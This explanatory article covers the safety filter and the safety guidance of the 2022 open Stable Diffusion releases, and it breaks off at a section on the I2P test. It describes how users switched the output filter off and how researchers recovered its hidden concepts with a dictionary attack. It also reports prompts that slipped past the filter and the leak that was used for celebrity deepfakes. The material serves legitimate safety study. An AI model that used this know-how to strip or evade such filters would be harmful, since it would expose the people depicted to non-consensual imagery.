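# How the safety filter and safety guidance of open Stable Diffusion releases were disabled

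## What was released in August 2022

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which turns a written description into a picture. The start-up Stability AI released it to the public on 22 August 2022, together with researchers from the company Runway and from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU). Other systems of the time could do much the same, but anyone could download Stable Diffusion's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run them on a personal computer with a good enough graphics card. Models released this way are said to have open weights. A week after the release, Simon Willison (2022) compared the model with OpenAI's DALL-E in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* and wrote that "they released the whole thing".

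DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, made pictures from users' descriptions. It ran only on OpenAI's own servers, so OpenAI could apply its rules to every request, and users had no copy of the program to alter. Michigan Public (2022) reported in July, when OpenAI opened the system to more users, that DALL-E 2 produced nothing for a description that broke the content rules, and that people who kept trying risked losing their accounts. Users got 50 free images in the first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15.

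The public release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 included a safety checker, also known as the output filter, which inspects each finished image and blacks it out if it looks explicit. Users easily switched it off within days. Three months later, a separate group of researchers introduced safety guidance, which steers the image away from unwanted content while it is being generated. Most users never adopted it.

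### How the model makes an image

A prompt passes through a text encoder, then a denoising network that runs many times over, and finally an image decoder. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, the two lead developers, describe these pieces in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. (A model card is the document in which developers set out a model's data, uses and limits; CompVis is the research group in which the two did the underlying work.)

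The text encoder turns the words of the prompt into numbers. Rombach and Esser took it ready-made from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. CLIP represents a text or an image as a vector (a long list of numbers) called a CLIP embedding. The embeddings of a picture and a fitting description are close together. Stable Diffusion keeps a separate vector for each word or word fragment rather than one for the whole prompt, and the denoising network uses all of them.

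The denoising network, a U-Net, does most of the computation. To train it, the developers took images with captions, added random noise to each image, and had the network estimate that noise. To reduce its error, the network had to learn what images with such captions look like. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure random noise. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts a small part of that estimate, and the network makes a fresh estimate from the slightly cleaner result. The process takes many small steps because removing all the noise at once would be extremely hard. CompVis set the default at 50 steps.

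The network performs these steps on a compressed version of the picture, the latent, which has one eighth of the picture's height and width. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, while its latent has 16,384, 48 times fewer. This reduction is a large part of why the model fits on a home computer. Stability AI put the memory requirement of the released version at 6.9 gigabytes. After the last step, the image decoder expands the latent into a full picture, and only then is there a finished image for a filter to inspect.

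### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, the denoising network follows the prompt rather loosely. Nearly all users therefore run it with classifier-free guidance, a rule that exaggerates the prompt's influence at every step. (The "classifier" in the name has nothing to do with the safety checker. Earlier methods needed an additional classifier to steer the image, and this one does not.) Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, write the rule as follows:

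$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c_p) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c_p$ is the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise estimate from the network with weights $\theta$. The network makes this estimate twice at each step, once without the prompt, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, and once with it, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p)$. The user chooses the guidance scale $s_g$, typically between 0 and 20. The left-hand side, with the tilde, is the combined estimate that the program then uses.

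For example, the network might estimate noise of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it for one of the 16,384 numbers in the latent. At a scale of 1, the formula returns 0.30, the estimate with the prompt. At CompVis' default scale of 7.5, it returns 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.95. The scale amplifies only what the prompt changes, so it has no effect where the two estimates agree. Very high scales tend to cause visible artefacts in the image.

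The network can make an estimate without a prompt because the developers withheld the caption from a tenth of the training examples in the later rounds of training. That ability is in the weights, but the formula is in the sampling code, the program that runs the weights step by step. Anyone who has that code can change the scale, add a term or remove one. Safety guidance is one such added term.

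### The parts of the release and who supplied them

"Stable Diffusion" in August 2022 was a bundle of separate things, and only some of them are necessary to make a picture.

| Part | What it does | Who supplied it | Can a user make images without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Researchers at LMU and Runway, on Stability AI's computers; Hugging Face hosted the files | No |
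| Sampling code | Runs the weights step by step and saves the picture | CompVis (its own script) and Hugging Face (the Diffusers library) | Only with other sampling code in its place |
| Safety checker | Inspects the finished picture and blacks it out if flagged | Hugging Face, in Diffusers; Stability AI describes it as its own work in cooperation with Hugging Face | Yes |
| Licence | Sets the terms of use | Rombach, Esser and contributors | Yes; it binds the user and has no effect on the software |

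Rombach, at LMU, and Esser, at Runway, led the project. They had developed the underlying method, latent diffusion, with colleagues at CompVis when the group was still at Heidelberg University. Stability AI provided money and computing power. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a month of training on the company's cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 processors. The model card lists 256 processors and 150,000 hours for the training run itself, which is about 24 days if the hours count each processor separately. Stability AI thanked EleutherAI, a collective of open-source researchers, for its support.

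Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, offered the weights for download, and its open-source library Diffusers became the main official way to run them. CompVis also published its own sampling script, but told users that it expected Diffusers to be developed more actively.

The safety checker is a separate model with its own weights. On the download page for version 1.4 of the model, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, it has its own folder beside those for the text encoder, the U-Net and the autoencoder, which includes the image decoder. The U-Net does not depend on it. Before the checker was added, the CompVis script decoded the latent and saved the picture. A code change recorded by Esser, *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'*, then made the script pass the decoded picture through the checker and save whatever the checker returned. The change did not alter the text encoder, the denoising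 steps or the decoder.

CompVis's documentation for the public release, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022), describes the checker only as a way "to reduce the probability of explicit outputs". The script that ran the checker also added an invisible watermark to each image so that others could identify it as machine-made. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme* later added a note to the version 1.4 model card that the model is intended to be used with the checker, but the weights load and run without it.

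### The training images

The checker was important because nobody had removed sexual images from the training data. The data came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images scraped from the web and supplied by the German non-profit LAION. Stable Diffusion was trained first on the English-language part, which has over 2.32 billion image-caption pairs, and then on smaller subsets.

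LAION had marked the images it judged potentially inappropriate but left them in the collection. As Schramowski and colleagues explain, it did so partly to help research on safety and bias, and it let users of the data decide whether to include them. The developers of Stable Diffusion did. For the later rounds of training, they kept only images of at least 512 by 512 pixels that probably had no watermark and that scored above 5 in a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. They did not filter out sexual content, although LAION's marks would have made at least a rough filter possible. CompVis warned in the model card that LAION-5B includes adult images and is "not fit for product use" unless developers add safety measures of their own.

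Schramowski and colleagues tested what the model had learned from its training data by prompting it with the name of a nationality or country followed by the word "body". They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries and used an automatic classifier to count the explicit nudes. The average was 35%, and for Japan the share exceeded 75%. In the training data, 90% of the 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body" showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. The prompts are ambiguous and invite undressed figures more than most do, so these percentages do not describe ordinary use. The results do show that the model could produce nudity for people who had not asked for it, and that the pattern followed the training data.

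Other developers had dealt with the same problem by not releasing their models, by keeping them behind guardrails on their own servers, or by rigorously filtering the training data before publishing. The Stable Diffusion team published a model trained on unfiltered data, and the safety checker was the only technical barrier between the model's output and the user.

### From the research release to the public release

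Stability AI announced the release in two stages. On 10 August 2022 it opened the model to researchers who applied for access, just over a thousand of them according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The written terms at this stage, in the code repository *stable diffusion* (Rombach, 2022), limited the weights to research and forbade recipients to pass them on without the developers' consent. Stability AI had also been running a test with more than 10,000 people, who were making 1.7 million images a day.

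The restriction on sharing failed within about a week. The AI Incident Database entry *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August. Someone had reportedly leaked the model on the anonymous forum 4chan, where users made pornographic images of celebrities with it. The entry relies on a single TechCrunch article, so the exact day is less certain than the order of events. The news outlet ActuIA also reported that the leak and the use on 4chan came before the public release.

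The research release had no output filter. Rando, Paleka and colleagues traced the code's history in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) and found that the filter was added only three days before the public release, which puts it at 19 August. The upload history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022) shows that the filter's weights were added to the version 1.4 page on 20 August. If the database's date for the leak is right, the people who ran the leaked copies had no official filter to switch off.

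The public release followed on 22 August, twelve days after the first announcement. Rando and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at ETH Zurich, see this haste as a missed opportunity because they argue that a staged release helps developers understand a model's limits before everyone has it. The first stage could reveal something about the model but very little about the filter, which outsiders had for at most three days before the public release.

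On the same day, CompVis replaced the research-only terms with the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which permits commercial use and prohibits a list of harmful uses. CompVis's documentation still called the weights "research artifacts" and advised against building products on them without further safety measures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, by contrast, described the checker as an "AI-based Safety Classifier included by default in the overall software package". It said that the classifier removes outputs the user may not want and that its parameters "can be readily adjusted", and it invited the community to suggest improvements.

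This description presents the filter as a convenience for the user, much like a safe-search setting. Such a filter does not protect someone who wants explicit images, and Stability AI told users in advance that they could change the settings. The celebrities depicted in the images on 4chan had a different interest in the filter, and the announcement did not mention anyone in their position.

The research release of Stable Diffusion had no safety filter, as ETCentric reported on 18 August, but the model gained one the next day, which was on by default. The August release had no safety guidance. Schramowski and colleagues, who worked independently of Stability AI, introduced it in November 2022, and in Diffusers it was a separate pipeline that users had to select. Accounts of the episode often get this starting point wrong, saying either that Stable Diffusion arrived without any filter or that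 users removed both a built-in filter and built-in safety guidance.

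## How the output filter decides which images to block

The safety checker's only input is the finished picture, so the prompt doesn't affect the decision. It treats a nude the same way whether or not the user asked for one. Rando and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from the public source code in September 2022 because the developers had published no description of it.

### From a picture to a score

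The program first shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, less than a fifth of the pixels in a 512 by 512 image, and adjusts the colour values to resemble those of CLIP's training images. The result goes into a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, named for its large "vision transformer", a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches 14 pixels wide. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text half to encode prompts, but the checker uses the image half, which outputs an embedding of 768 numbers.

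The checker also holds 17 stored vectors of the same length. Each is the CLIP embedding of a word or short phrase for something that the developers wanted to block, and Rando and colleagues call these the sensitive concepts. CLIP puts matching pictures and texts close together, and the checker measures this nearness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

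$$\cos(v, c_i) = \frac{v \cdot c_i}{\|v\|\,\|c_i\|}$$

Here $v$ is the picture's embedding and $c_i$ is the vector for concept $i$. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) are nearly parallel, and their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. CLIP's similarity between a picture and a text stays far below 1 even when the text fits the picture well, which is why the checker uses low thresholds, between 0.18 and 0.22 depending on the concept.

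If the picture's similarity to any one concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the program replaces the whole picture with a black one. It does not add up or average the comparisons, so a picture that falls just short on all 17 concepts passes unchanged. Diffusers also displays a warning about potentially unsuitable content, which suggests trying another prompt or seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) but does not name the concept that matched.

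Most of the safety checker is a general-purpose image encoder. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) gives the checker's size as 888 megabytes, almost all of which is the encoder. (NSFW, "not safe for work", refers to sexual or otherwise offensive content.) The part that defines what is unsafe consists of the 17 concept vectors, three further vectors for children, and a threshold for each. Together these contain 15,380 numbers, fewer than the latent of a single image. The developers picked the concepts and set the thresholds themselves instead of training the checker on examples of acceptable and unacceptable images. Hugging Face's note for the model card calls the thresholds "hand-engineered". A team can build such a filter quickly, which may have mattered because this one arrived three days before the public release.

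### A stricter rule for pictures of children

The other three vectors are the "special care" concepts, which all represent children. The program compares the picture with these first. Each has its own threshold, between 0.19 and 0.22. If the picture's similarity to any of them exceeds its threshold, the program applies a stricter test for the 17 sensitive concepts.

The source code by Hugging Face (2023) shows how. For each sensitive concept the program computes a score:

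$$\text{score}_i = \cos(v, c_i) - \tau_i + \delta$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the threshold for concept $i$, and $\delta$ is an adjustment that equals 0.01 if the picture matched a special-care concept and 0 otherwise. The program rounds each score to three decimal places and blocks the picture if any of the 17 scores is above zero. The table shows this calculation for one concept with a threshold of 0.19, assuming the other 16 scores are below zero.

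| Similarity to the concept | Special-care match? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 | No | 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005 | Picture goes through |
| 0.185 | Yes | 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005 | Picture turns black |
| 0.175 | Yes | 0.175 − 0.19 + 0.01 = −0.005 | Picture goes through |
| 0.195 | No | 0.195 − 0.19 = 0.005 | Picture turns black |

The third row shows that resemblance to a child never blocks a picture by itself. That is sensible, since most pictures of children are harmless, and it means the special-care rule can only affect pictures that already come close to one of the 17 sensitive concepts. The adjustment does not grow with the number of matches, so a picture that matches all three special-care concepts gets the same 0.01 as a picture that matches one. This adjustment is less trivial than it looks, because the 17 thresholds all lie within 0.04 of each other.

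The adjustment is zero by default. According to a comment in the code, developers can raise it to make the filter stronger, but this also blocks more harmless images. This is one example of the adjustability that Stability AI advertised on release day.

The printed pseudocode in the paper by Rando and colleagues reverses the adjustment. It sets the adjustment to 0 when a picture matches a special-care concept and to 0.01 when it does not, which would make the filter laxer for pictures of children than for other pictures. The paper's main text correctly describes the rule, which is that a match adds 0.01 to every score. Both versions of the routine in the Hugging Face code file follow this rule.

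### What the hidden concepts were

The developers published the 17 vectors but not the words they encode. An embedding cannot be translated back into text, but anyone with the same CLIP model can embed a guess and compare it with the published vectors. The same phrase always produces the same vector, so a correct guess has a similarity of 1.

Rando and colleagues used this to run a dictionary attack, a method intruders use to recover weak passwords from their scrambled form. They assembled the 10,000 most common English words, several public lists of offensive words, the names of large Reddit forums, and a list of body parts. Before embedding these lists, they had to find out which version of CLIP the checker used, which they found only in code changes that the developers had not yet merged. Embedding the lists and comparing them then took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone can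 rent for less than a dollar.

The search recovered 15 of the 17 sensitive concepts exactly. For the other two, the best guesses reached similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. It also recovered two of the three special-care concepts exactly and reached a similarity of 0.94 on the third. After the paper appeared, someone pointed Rando and colleagues to a plain-text list in a code repository belonging to LAION, the supplier of the training images. The list confirmed their results and supplied the missing phrases. It also contained five special-care concepts, while Stable Diffusion uses three, and they could not explain the difference.

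All 17 sensitive concepts refer to nudity or sex. When Rando and colleagues prompted the model for violent, gory or otherwise disturbing images, the filter did not block them. Violent pictures of children passed too, because the special-care rule only raises scores on the sexual concepts. The team also found that some prompts produced sexual images that the filter failed to block.

The filter's list of blocked concepts is narrower than the developers' own list of prohibited uses. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) reproduces the prohibited uses from the model card, which include depictions of "egregious violence and gore" and impersonating people without their consent. The filter checks for neither. OpenAI at the time refused to let DALL-E make realistic pictures of public figures, while Stable Diffusion made them freely, and its filter could not tell whether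 the person in a picture was real. The filter would black out a faked picture of a celebrity if it was sexual enough, but would let through any other faked picture of the same person.

The gap in the list was technically easy to narrow. The checker needs no training, so a developer can add a concept by embedding one more phrase and choosing a threshold for it. Choosing a good threshold for violence would have been harder. Violence is a looser category than nudity and overlaps with war photography, film stills and religious painting, so a threshold low enough to catch much of it would probably have blocked many other images too. Boykis, who had worked on content moderation, expected the list to grow, because moderators' lists in her experience are very long and 17 entries were "just the very start".

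### Harmless pictures that turned black

The checker also blocks some pictures that contain nothing sexual. Boykis asked for an image involving dolphins to illustrate a blog post and got a black square with no explanation. She could only infer that the picture's embedding was near one of the 17 concepts.

Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of the 15 resulting images, none of them explicit. It blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". By their account, pictures of Trump happen to lie close to one of the sensitive concepts in CLIP's space. Fifteen images from one prompt can't show how often the filter goes wrong in general, but the comparison does isolate the cause, because only the identity of the person changed. The team also gave the filter some abstract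 images that a Twitter user had shared, and these matched a special-care concept and at least one sexual one.

The best source on how often the checker blocks harmless images is the audit by Leu and colleagues, which ran three NSFW classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's checker, on large collections of safe, ordinary photographs. The checker flagged 1.1% of 11,685 pictures without people, 1.2% of 11,628 everyday scenes from the research collection MSCOCO, and 4.7% of 11,106 pictures from Google's Conceptual Captions, which Google gathered from the web with looser rules. At these rates, a user who makes a hundred harmless pictures would lose between one and five of them, though the rate for generated images may differ from the rate for real photographs.

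The checker wrongly flagged 5.5% of the pictures of women and 4.1% of the pictures of men in the Google collection, while the two rates were practically equal on MSCOCO. The gap was much larger for LAION's own classifier, also in the audit, which wrongly flagged 18.5% of the women and 0.7% of the men in the Google collection. Pictures of people with lighter skin drew more false alarms than pictures of people with darker skin (5.2% against 1.6%), but Leu and colleagues advise caution with that comparison because the collection has about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin.

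Age made the largest difference. The checker flagged 9.1% of pictures of children under 15, 6.8% of people aged 15 to 29, and 4.0% of those aged 30 to 64. The rate for people 65 and over was 5.8%, but that comes from just 13 pictures. Leu and colleagues call the high rate for children unexplained, though they note that many of the flagged pictures show babies in nappies or without clothes. The special-care rule probably also contributes, since it adds 0.01 to every score when a picture resembles a child. The audit describes the checker's 17 concepts but does not mention the three special-care concepts.

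The auditors masked random regions of pictures and observed how the checker's result changed to find which parts triggered it. In the flagged food pictures, the triggers were sausages, bananas and the holes of doughnuts. Neither of the other two classifiers flagged these pictures. The auditors suspected that some of the hidden concepts "may represent shapes similar to those items", and the recovered list of concepts supports this.

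### How often the checker gets it right

Leu and colleagues measured the checker's false alarms but not how often it misses unsafe images, because good collections of labelled explicit images are scarce and downloading and keeping them is ethically awkward. Other researchers have measured the misses, and the checker's results ranged from respectable to very poor, mostly because each team defined an unsafe image differently.

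*Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) gives the clearest breakdown. It proposes a new safeguard and compares it with older ones on version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, sorted by type of content. These are the shares of images that counted as unsafe with and without the checker, and the relative reduction that follows from them:

| Type of content | Without the checker | With the checker | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
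| Sexual | 23% | 8% | 65% |
| Harassment | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% | 22% |
| Shocking | 37% | 31% | 16% |
| Violence | 32% | 28% | 13% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 24% | 11% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 22% | 4% |
| Overall | 27% | 21% | 22% |

The checker removed about two thirds of the unsafe images in the sexual category and an eighth of those in the violent one. The small reductions outside the sexual category probably come from images that also contain some nudity, and from false alarms on images that were unsafe for another reason. The team that made the comparison was promoting a rival method, but the pattern is what one would expect from the checker's list of concepts.

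The most recent measurement is also the least favorable to Stable Diffusion's checker. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared three automatic classifiers with human judgement to choose one for labelling tens of thousands of generated images. Two people independently labelled a random sample of 400 images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's checker agreed with their labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from an earlier research project on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service, on 89.2%.

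With only two possible answers, a coin toss would agree about half the time, so 59% is a weak result. The test was also harsh, because Leng and colleagues counted violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as unsafe along with sexual ones, and used images from newer models than the one the checker was made for. The 59% figure combines misses and false alarms, so it does not show how much of the shortfall is violence that the checker cannot detect. It does show that the checker is a poor general-purpose safety classifier, and adopting it as one today is a mistake because better tools are available.

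Two further evaluations use measures that distinguish the kinds of error. Precision is the share of blocked images that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe images that the filter blocked. The F1 score combines the two into a number between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high.

For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled about 10,000 images from LAION-5B and Lexica, a public gallery of AI-generated pictures. They tested each classifier only on the categories it covers, out of 11 categories of unsafe content. Stable Diffusion's safety checker reached an F1 score of 0.833 on real-world images and 0.727 on AI-generated ones. The lower score is the relevant one here because Stable Diffusion's output is all AI-generated. Qu and colleagues found that AI-generated images differ from photographs in quality, style and layout, and that several classifiers perform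 worse on them.

*DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) lists much lower scores for the checker, with a precision of 0.59, a recall of 0.52 and an F1 score of 0.55. It credits these figures to *Unsafe Diffusion*, a 2023 paper from the same group as *UnsafeBench*. By these numbers, the checker missed nearly half of the unsafe images, and about two in five of the images it blocked were harmless. The test material mixed ordinary captions with prompts from 4chan and Lexica, and its unsafe images included violent, disturbing, hateful and political ones. That variety probably explains most of the gap between the F1 score of 0.55 and the scores in *UnsafeBench*.

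A classifier that the 2023 team trained on only 800 images reached an F1 score of 0.82 on the same material. The team had chosen its categories to suit that test, which gives it an advantage, but its image encoder uses the same CLIP technology. The weakness of the 2022 checker therefore came less from CLIP than from the hand-picked list and hand-set thresholds on top of it. A modest amount of labelling and training would have produced a better filter.

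None of these scores can be exact, because people disagree about what is unsafe. The three annotators in *UnsafeBench* reached only moderate agreement (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The two annotators in the 2026 test agreed much more closely, at 0.786 on a similar scale.

### The dispute over undocumented filters

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the concepts. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings before publication, the Stable Diffusion team and the people at Hugging Face who had integrated the model acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words so that users wouldn't come across explicit terms. In its model-card note, Hugging Face wrote that the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter".

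The second reason no longer held after the dictionary attack. It was also weak from the start, because anyone who runs an open release can remove the checker. Keeping a filter's contents secret can only hinder people who cannot remove it, such as the customers of a website that runs the model on its own servers. Even there, secrecy gave little protection, since the vectors were public and the attack took a minute.

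The wish to spare users the explicit terms is more reasonable, and Rando and colleagues call it a valid point, but they think the harms of secrecy outweigh it. Their main argument rests on a long-standing principle of computer security, that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. Developers who built applications on Stable Diffusion could not tell what the filter covered. Someone who made a drawing app for children might have assumed that it blocked gore, and no documentation would have shown them that they needed a second filter. If the list of blocked concepts had been public, outsiders could have pointed out on the first day that it left out violence.

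Rando and colleagues also raise the possibility of censorship. A list of unlabelled vectors could contain anything, and a company or government could use the same mechanism to suppress pictures of a person or a cause. Their swimsuit test shows why this is hard to rule out from the outside. If pictures of one politician keep turning black, a user who cannot inspect the list cannot tell whether the block is deliberate or CLIP happens to place those pictures close to a blocked concept. Rando and colleagues make a similar criticism of OpenAI, which had described its DALL-E filter in general terms without saying exactly which concepts it blocked.

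As a compromise, the developers could have put the words in a separate file behind a content warning, which would have spared casual users while informing anyone who needed to know. LAION's plain-text list was close to this, but Stable Diffusion's documentation did not link to it, and the developers did not mention it when a Diffusers user publicly asked what the concepts were.

Besides the list, Rando and colleagues wanted developers to maintain a public record of their filters' known failures, like the software industry's catalogues of security flaws, and to name a contact to whom outsiders can report problems. They also published an online notebook that tests any image against the checker and shows which concepts it matched, information that Boykis lacked when the filter blocked her dolphins.

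The safety checker's documentation improved slowly. In September 2022 the checker had no model card. The later card, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, has "More information needed" in place of the developer's name, the licence and the description of the model. In 2024, nearly two years after Rando and colleagues had published the recovered concepts, Leu and colleagues still wrote that the details of the 17 concepts "have not been revealed", and had to guess why the checker flagged doughnuts.

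## How safety guidance steers an image during sampling

Safety guidance adjusts the noise estimate at each step so that unwanted content does not take shape. The user still gets a picture, whereas the safety checker blacks out the finished one. Schramowski and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt presented the method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. It needs no further training and no second model, because the denoising network itself supplies the information about what to avoid.

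### A third noise estimate

SLD adds a third noise estimate to the two used in classifier-free guidance. For this estimate, the network is given a text describing unwanted content (the unsafe concept) instead of the user's prompt. Schramowski and colleagues wrote one such text for general use, a list of 20 terms modelled on the content policies of services such as DALL-E. It covers topics including hate, suicide, nudity, blood, theft and weapons, so it is much broader than the checker's 17 sexual concepts. The list is plain text, so anyone can read and edit it.

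The formula below writes $\epsilon_0$ for the estimate without a prompt, $\epsilon_p$ for the estimate with the user's prompt and $\epsilon_S$ for the estimate with the unsafe concept:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_0 + s_g\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0 - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_0)$$

Without $\gamma$, this is the classifier-free guidance rule. The difference $\epsilon_S - \epsilon_0$ is the direction in which the unsafe concept would pull the image, and subtracting it pushes the image the other way. The factor $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of this push to apply:

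$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\bigl(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S|\bigr) & \text{if } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the safety threshold and $s_S$ is the safety scale. The program computes $\mu$ separately for each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent, so one part of the picture can change while another stays the same.

The second formula in the published paper has a maximum where the version above has a minimum, which is almost certainly a mistake. A maximum would keep $\mu$ from falling below 1 and let it grow without limit. But Schramowski and colleagues write in the same paper that they clip the factor to avoid artefacts and that a larger safety scale only sets more values to 1. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the Diffusers pipeline to the MindSpore framework, also caps the factor at 1.

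### One number worked through

SLD comes with four settings, and the one called Medium has a safety scale of 1000 and a threshold of 0.01. Suppose the guidance scale is 7.5 and, for one number in the latent, the network estimates 0.10 without a prompt, 0.30 with the prompt and 0.32 with the unsafe concept. Leaving momentum aside for now, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The prompt estimate minus the unsafe estimate is 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02. This is below the threshold of 0.01, so safety guidance acts on this number.
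2. The safety scale times the size of the gap is 1000 × 0.02 = 20, which the program caps at 1, so $\mu$ = 1.
3. The safety term $\gamma$ is 1 × (0.32 − 0.10) = 0.22.
4. The combined estimate is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.10 − 0.22) = −0.05.

Without safety guidance, the result would be 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.60. The prompt was moving this number almost exactly where the unsafe concept would have moved it, and the safety term cancels that change. With the printed maximum, $\mu$ would be 20 and the combined estimate would be −31.4, which would ruin the picture.

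If the unsafe estimate is 0.15 instead, the gap is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. That is above the threshold, so $\mu$ is 0 and the result stays at 1.60. At a safety scale of 1000, the method works almost like a switch, because any number that passes the threshold test gets the full push once the two estimates differ by more than 0.001.

The threshold test compares signed numbers, so reversing the signs of the estimates can change whether safety guidance acts. If the estimates are −0.10 without the prompt, −0.30 with it and −0.32 with the unsafe concept, the prompt again moves the estimate nearly as far as the unsafe concept would, but the gap is now +0.02, so safety guidance does nothing. Safety guidance can also act where the prompt has no influence. If the estimates are 0.10 both with and without the prompt and 0.32 with the unsafe concept, the result drops from 0.10 to −1.55. Safety guidance can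 therefore alter pictures whose prompts have nothing to do with the unsafe concept.

### Warm-up and momentum

The early denoising steps settle the composition of a picture, and the later ones fill in detail. To keep the composition intact, SLD doesn't apply safety guidance during the first steps (10 of the default 50 in the Medium setting), which Schramowski and colleagues call the warm-up. The longer the warm-up, the more the changes are limited to finer details.

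Momentum strengthens the push on numbers that the method keeps pushing in the same direction. The program keeps a running average $\nu$ of past safety terms, which starts at zero, and adds a share of it to the current one:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_0) + s_m\,\nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m\,\nu_t + (1 - \beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

The momentum scale $s_m$ sets the size of that share, and $\beta_m$ sets how slowly the average changes. If the basic push stays constant, the total settles at the basic push divided by $1 - s_m$. The push of 0.22 in the worked example would grow to about 0.31 in the Medium setting, and it would double at a momentum scale of 0.5, which the two strongest settings use. The average also builds up during the warm-up, before the program applies it, so safety guidance is already near full strength when the warm-up ends. This helps with unwanted content that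 fills much of the picture and has formed before safety guidance begins.

The four settings combine these parameters as follows:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum scale $s_m$ | $\beta_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

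The threshold matters most. Schramowski and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 0.03, but the Max setting uses 1. The two estimates rarely differ by that much, so at Max nearly every number in the latent passes the test and safety guidance pushes the whole picture from the first step.

Safety guidance has several settings because people disagree about what is inappropriate, and a professional artist needs different limits from a four-year-old. In the paper's examples, the Weak setting removed superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it suppressed nudity in plainly pornographic pictures but not always in those styled as oil paintings. With nude subjects, Medium tended to add a bikini, while Strong and Max added progressively more clothing, up to something like a dress. The paper recommends also running the safety checker for sensitive uses such as children's products.

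### How it differs from a negative prompt

Stable Diffusion users already had a simpler way to steer away from unwanted content, the negative prompt, which is a text naming what the picture should not contain. The program uses the estimate for that text in place of the estimate without a prompt, so the result in the notation above is $\epsilon_S + s_g(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$. A user could put all 20 terms on the list in the negative prompt and have a basic safeguard with no new software.

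The table gives the results for the two worked cases, with a guidance scale of 7.5:

| Estimate with the unsafe concept | No safeguard | SLD, Medium (without momentum) | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.60 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.275 |

Both methods cut the estimate sharply in the first case. In the second, SLD leaves the estimate unchanged, but the negative prompt still changes it because negative prompts have no threshold. Schramowski and colleagues consider this the main drawback of negative prompting, since it always produces a picture that differs considerably from the original. They add that people need negative prompts for ordinary artistic purposes and would lose that tool if a safeguard used the negative prompt instead.

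They also observed that SLD at Max often behaves much like a negative prompt. This is because, when $\mu$ is 1 everywhere, SLD without momentum reduces to $\epsilon_0 + s_g(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$. This differs from the negative-prompt rule only in the starting term, which the guidance scale does not multiply. Momentum is the main remaining difference, and it makes the push at Max considerably stronger.

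### The I2P test

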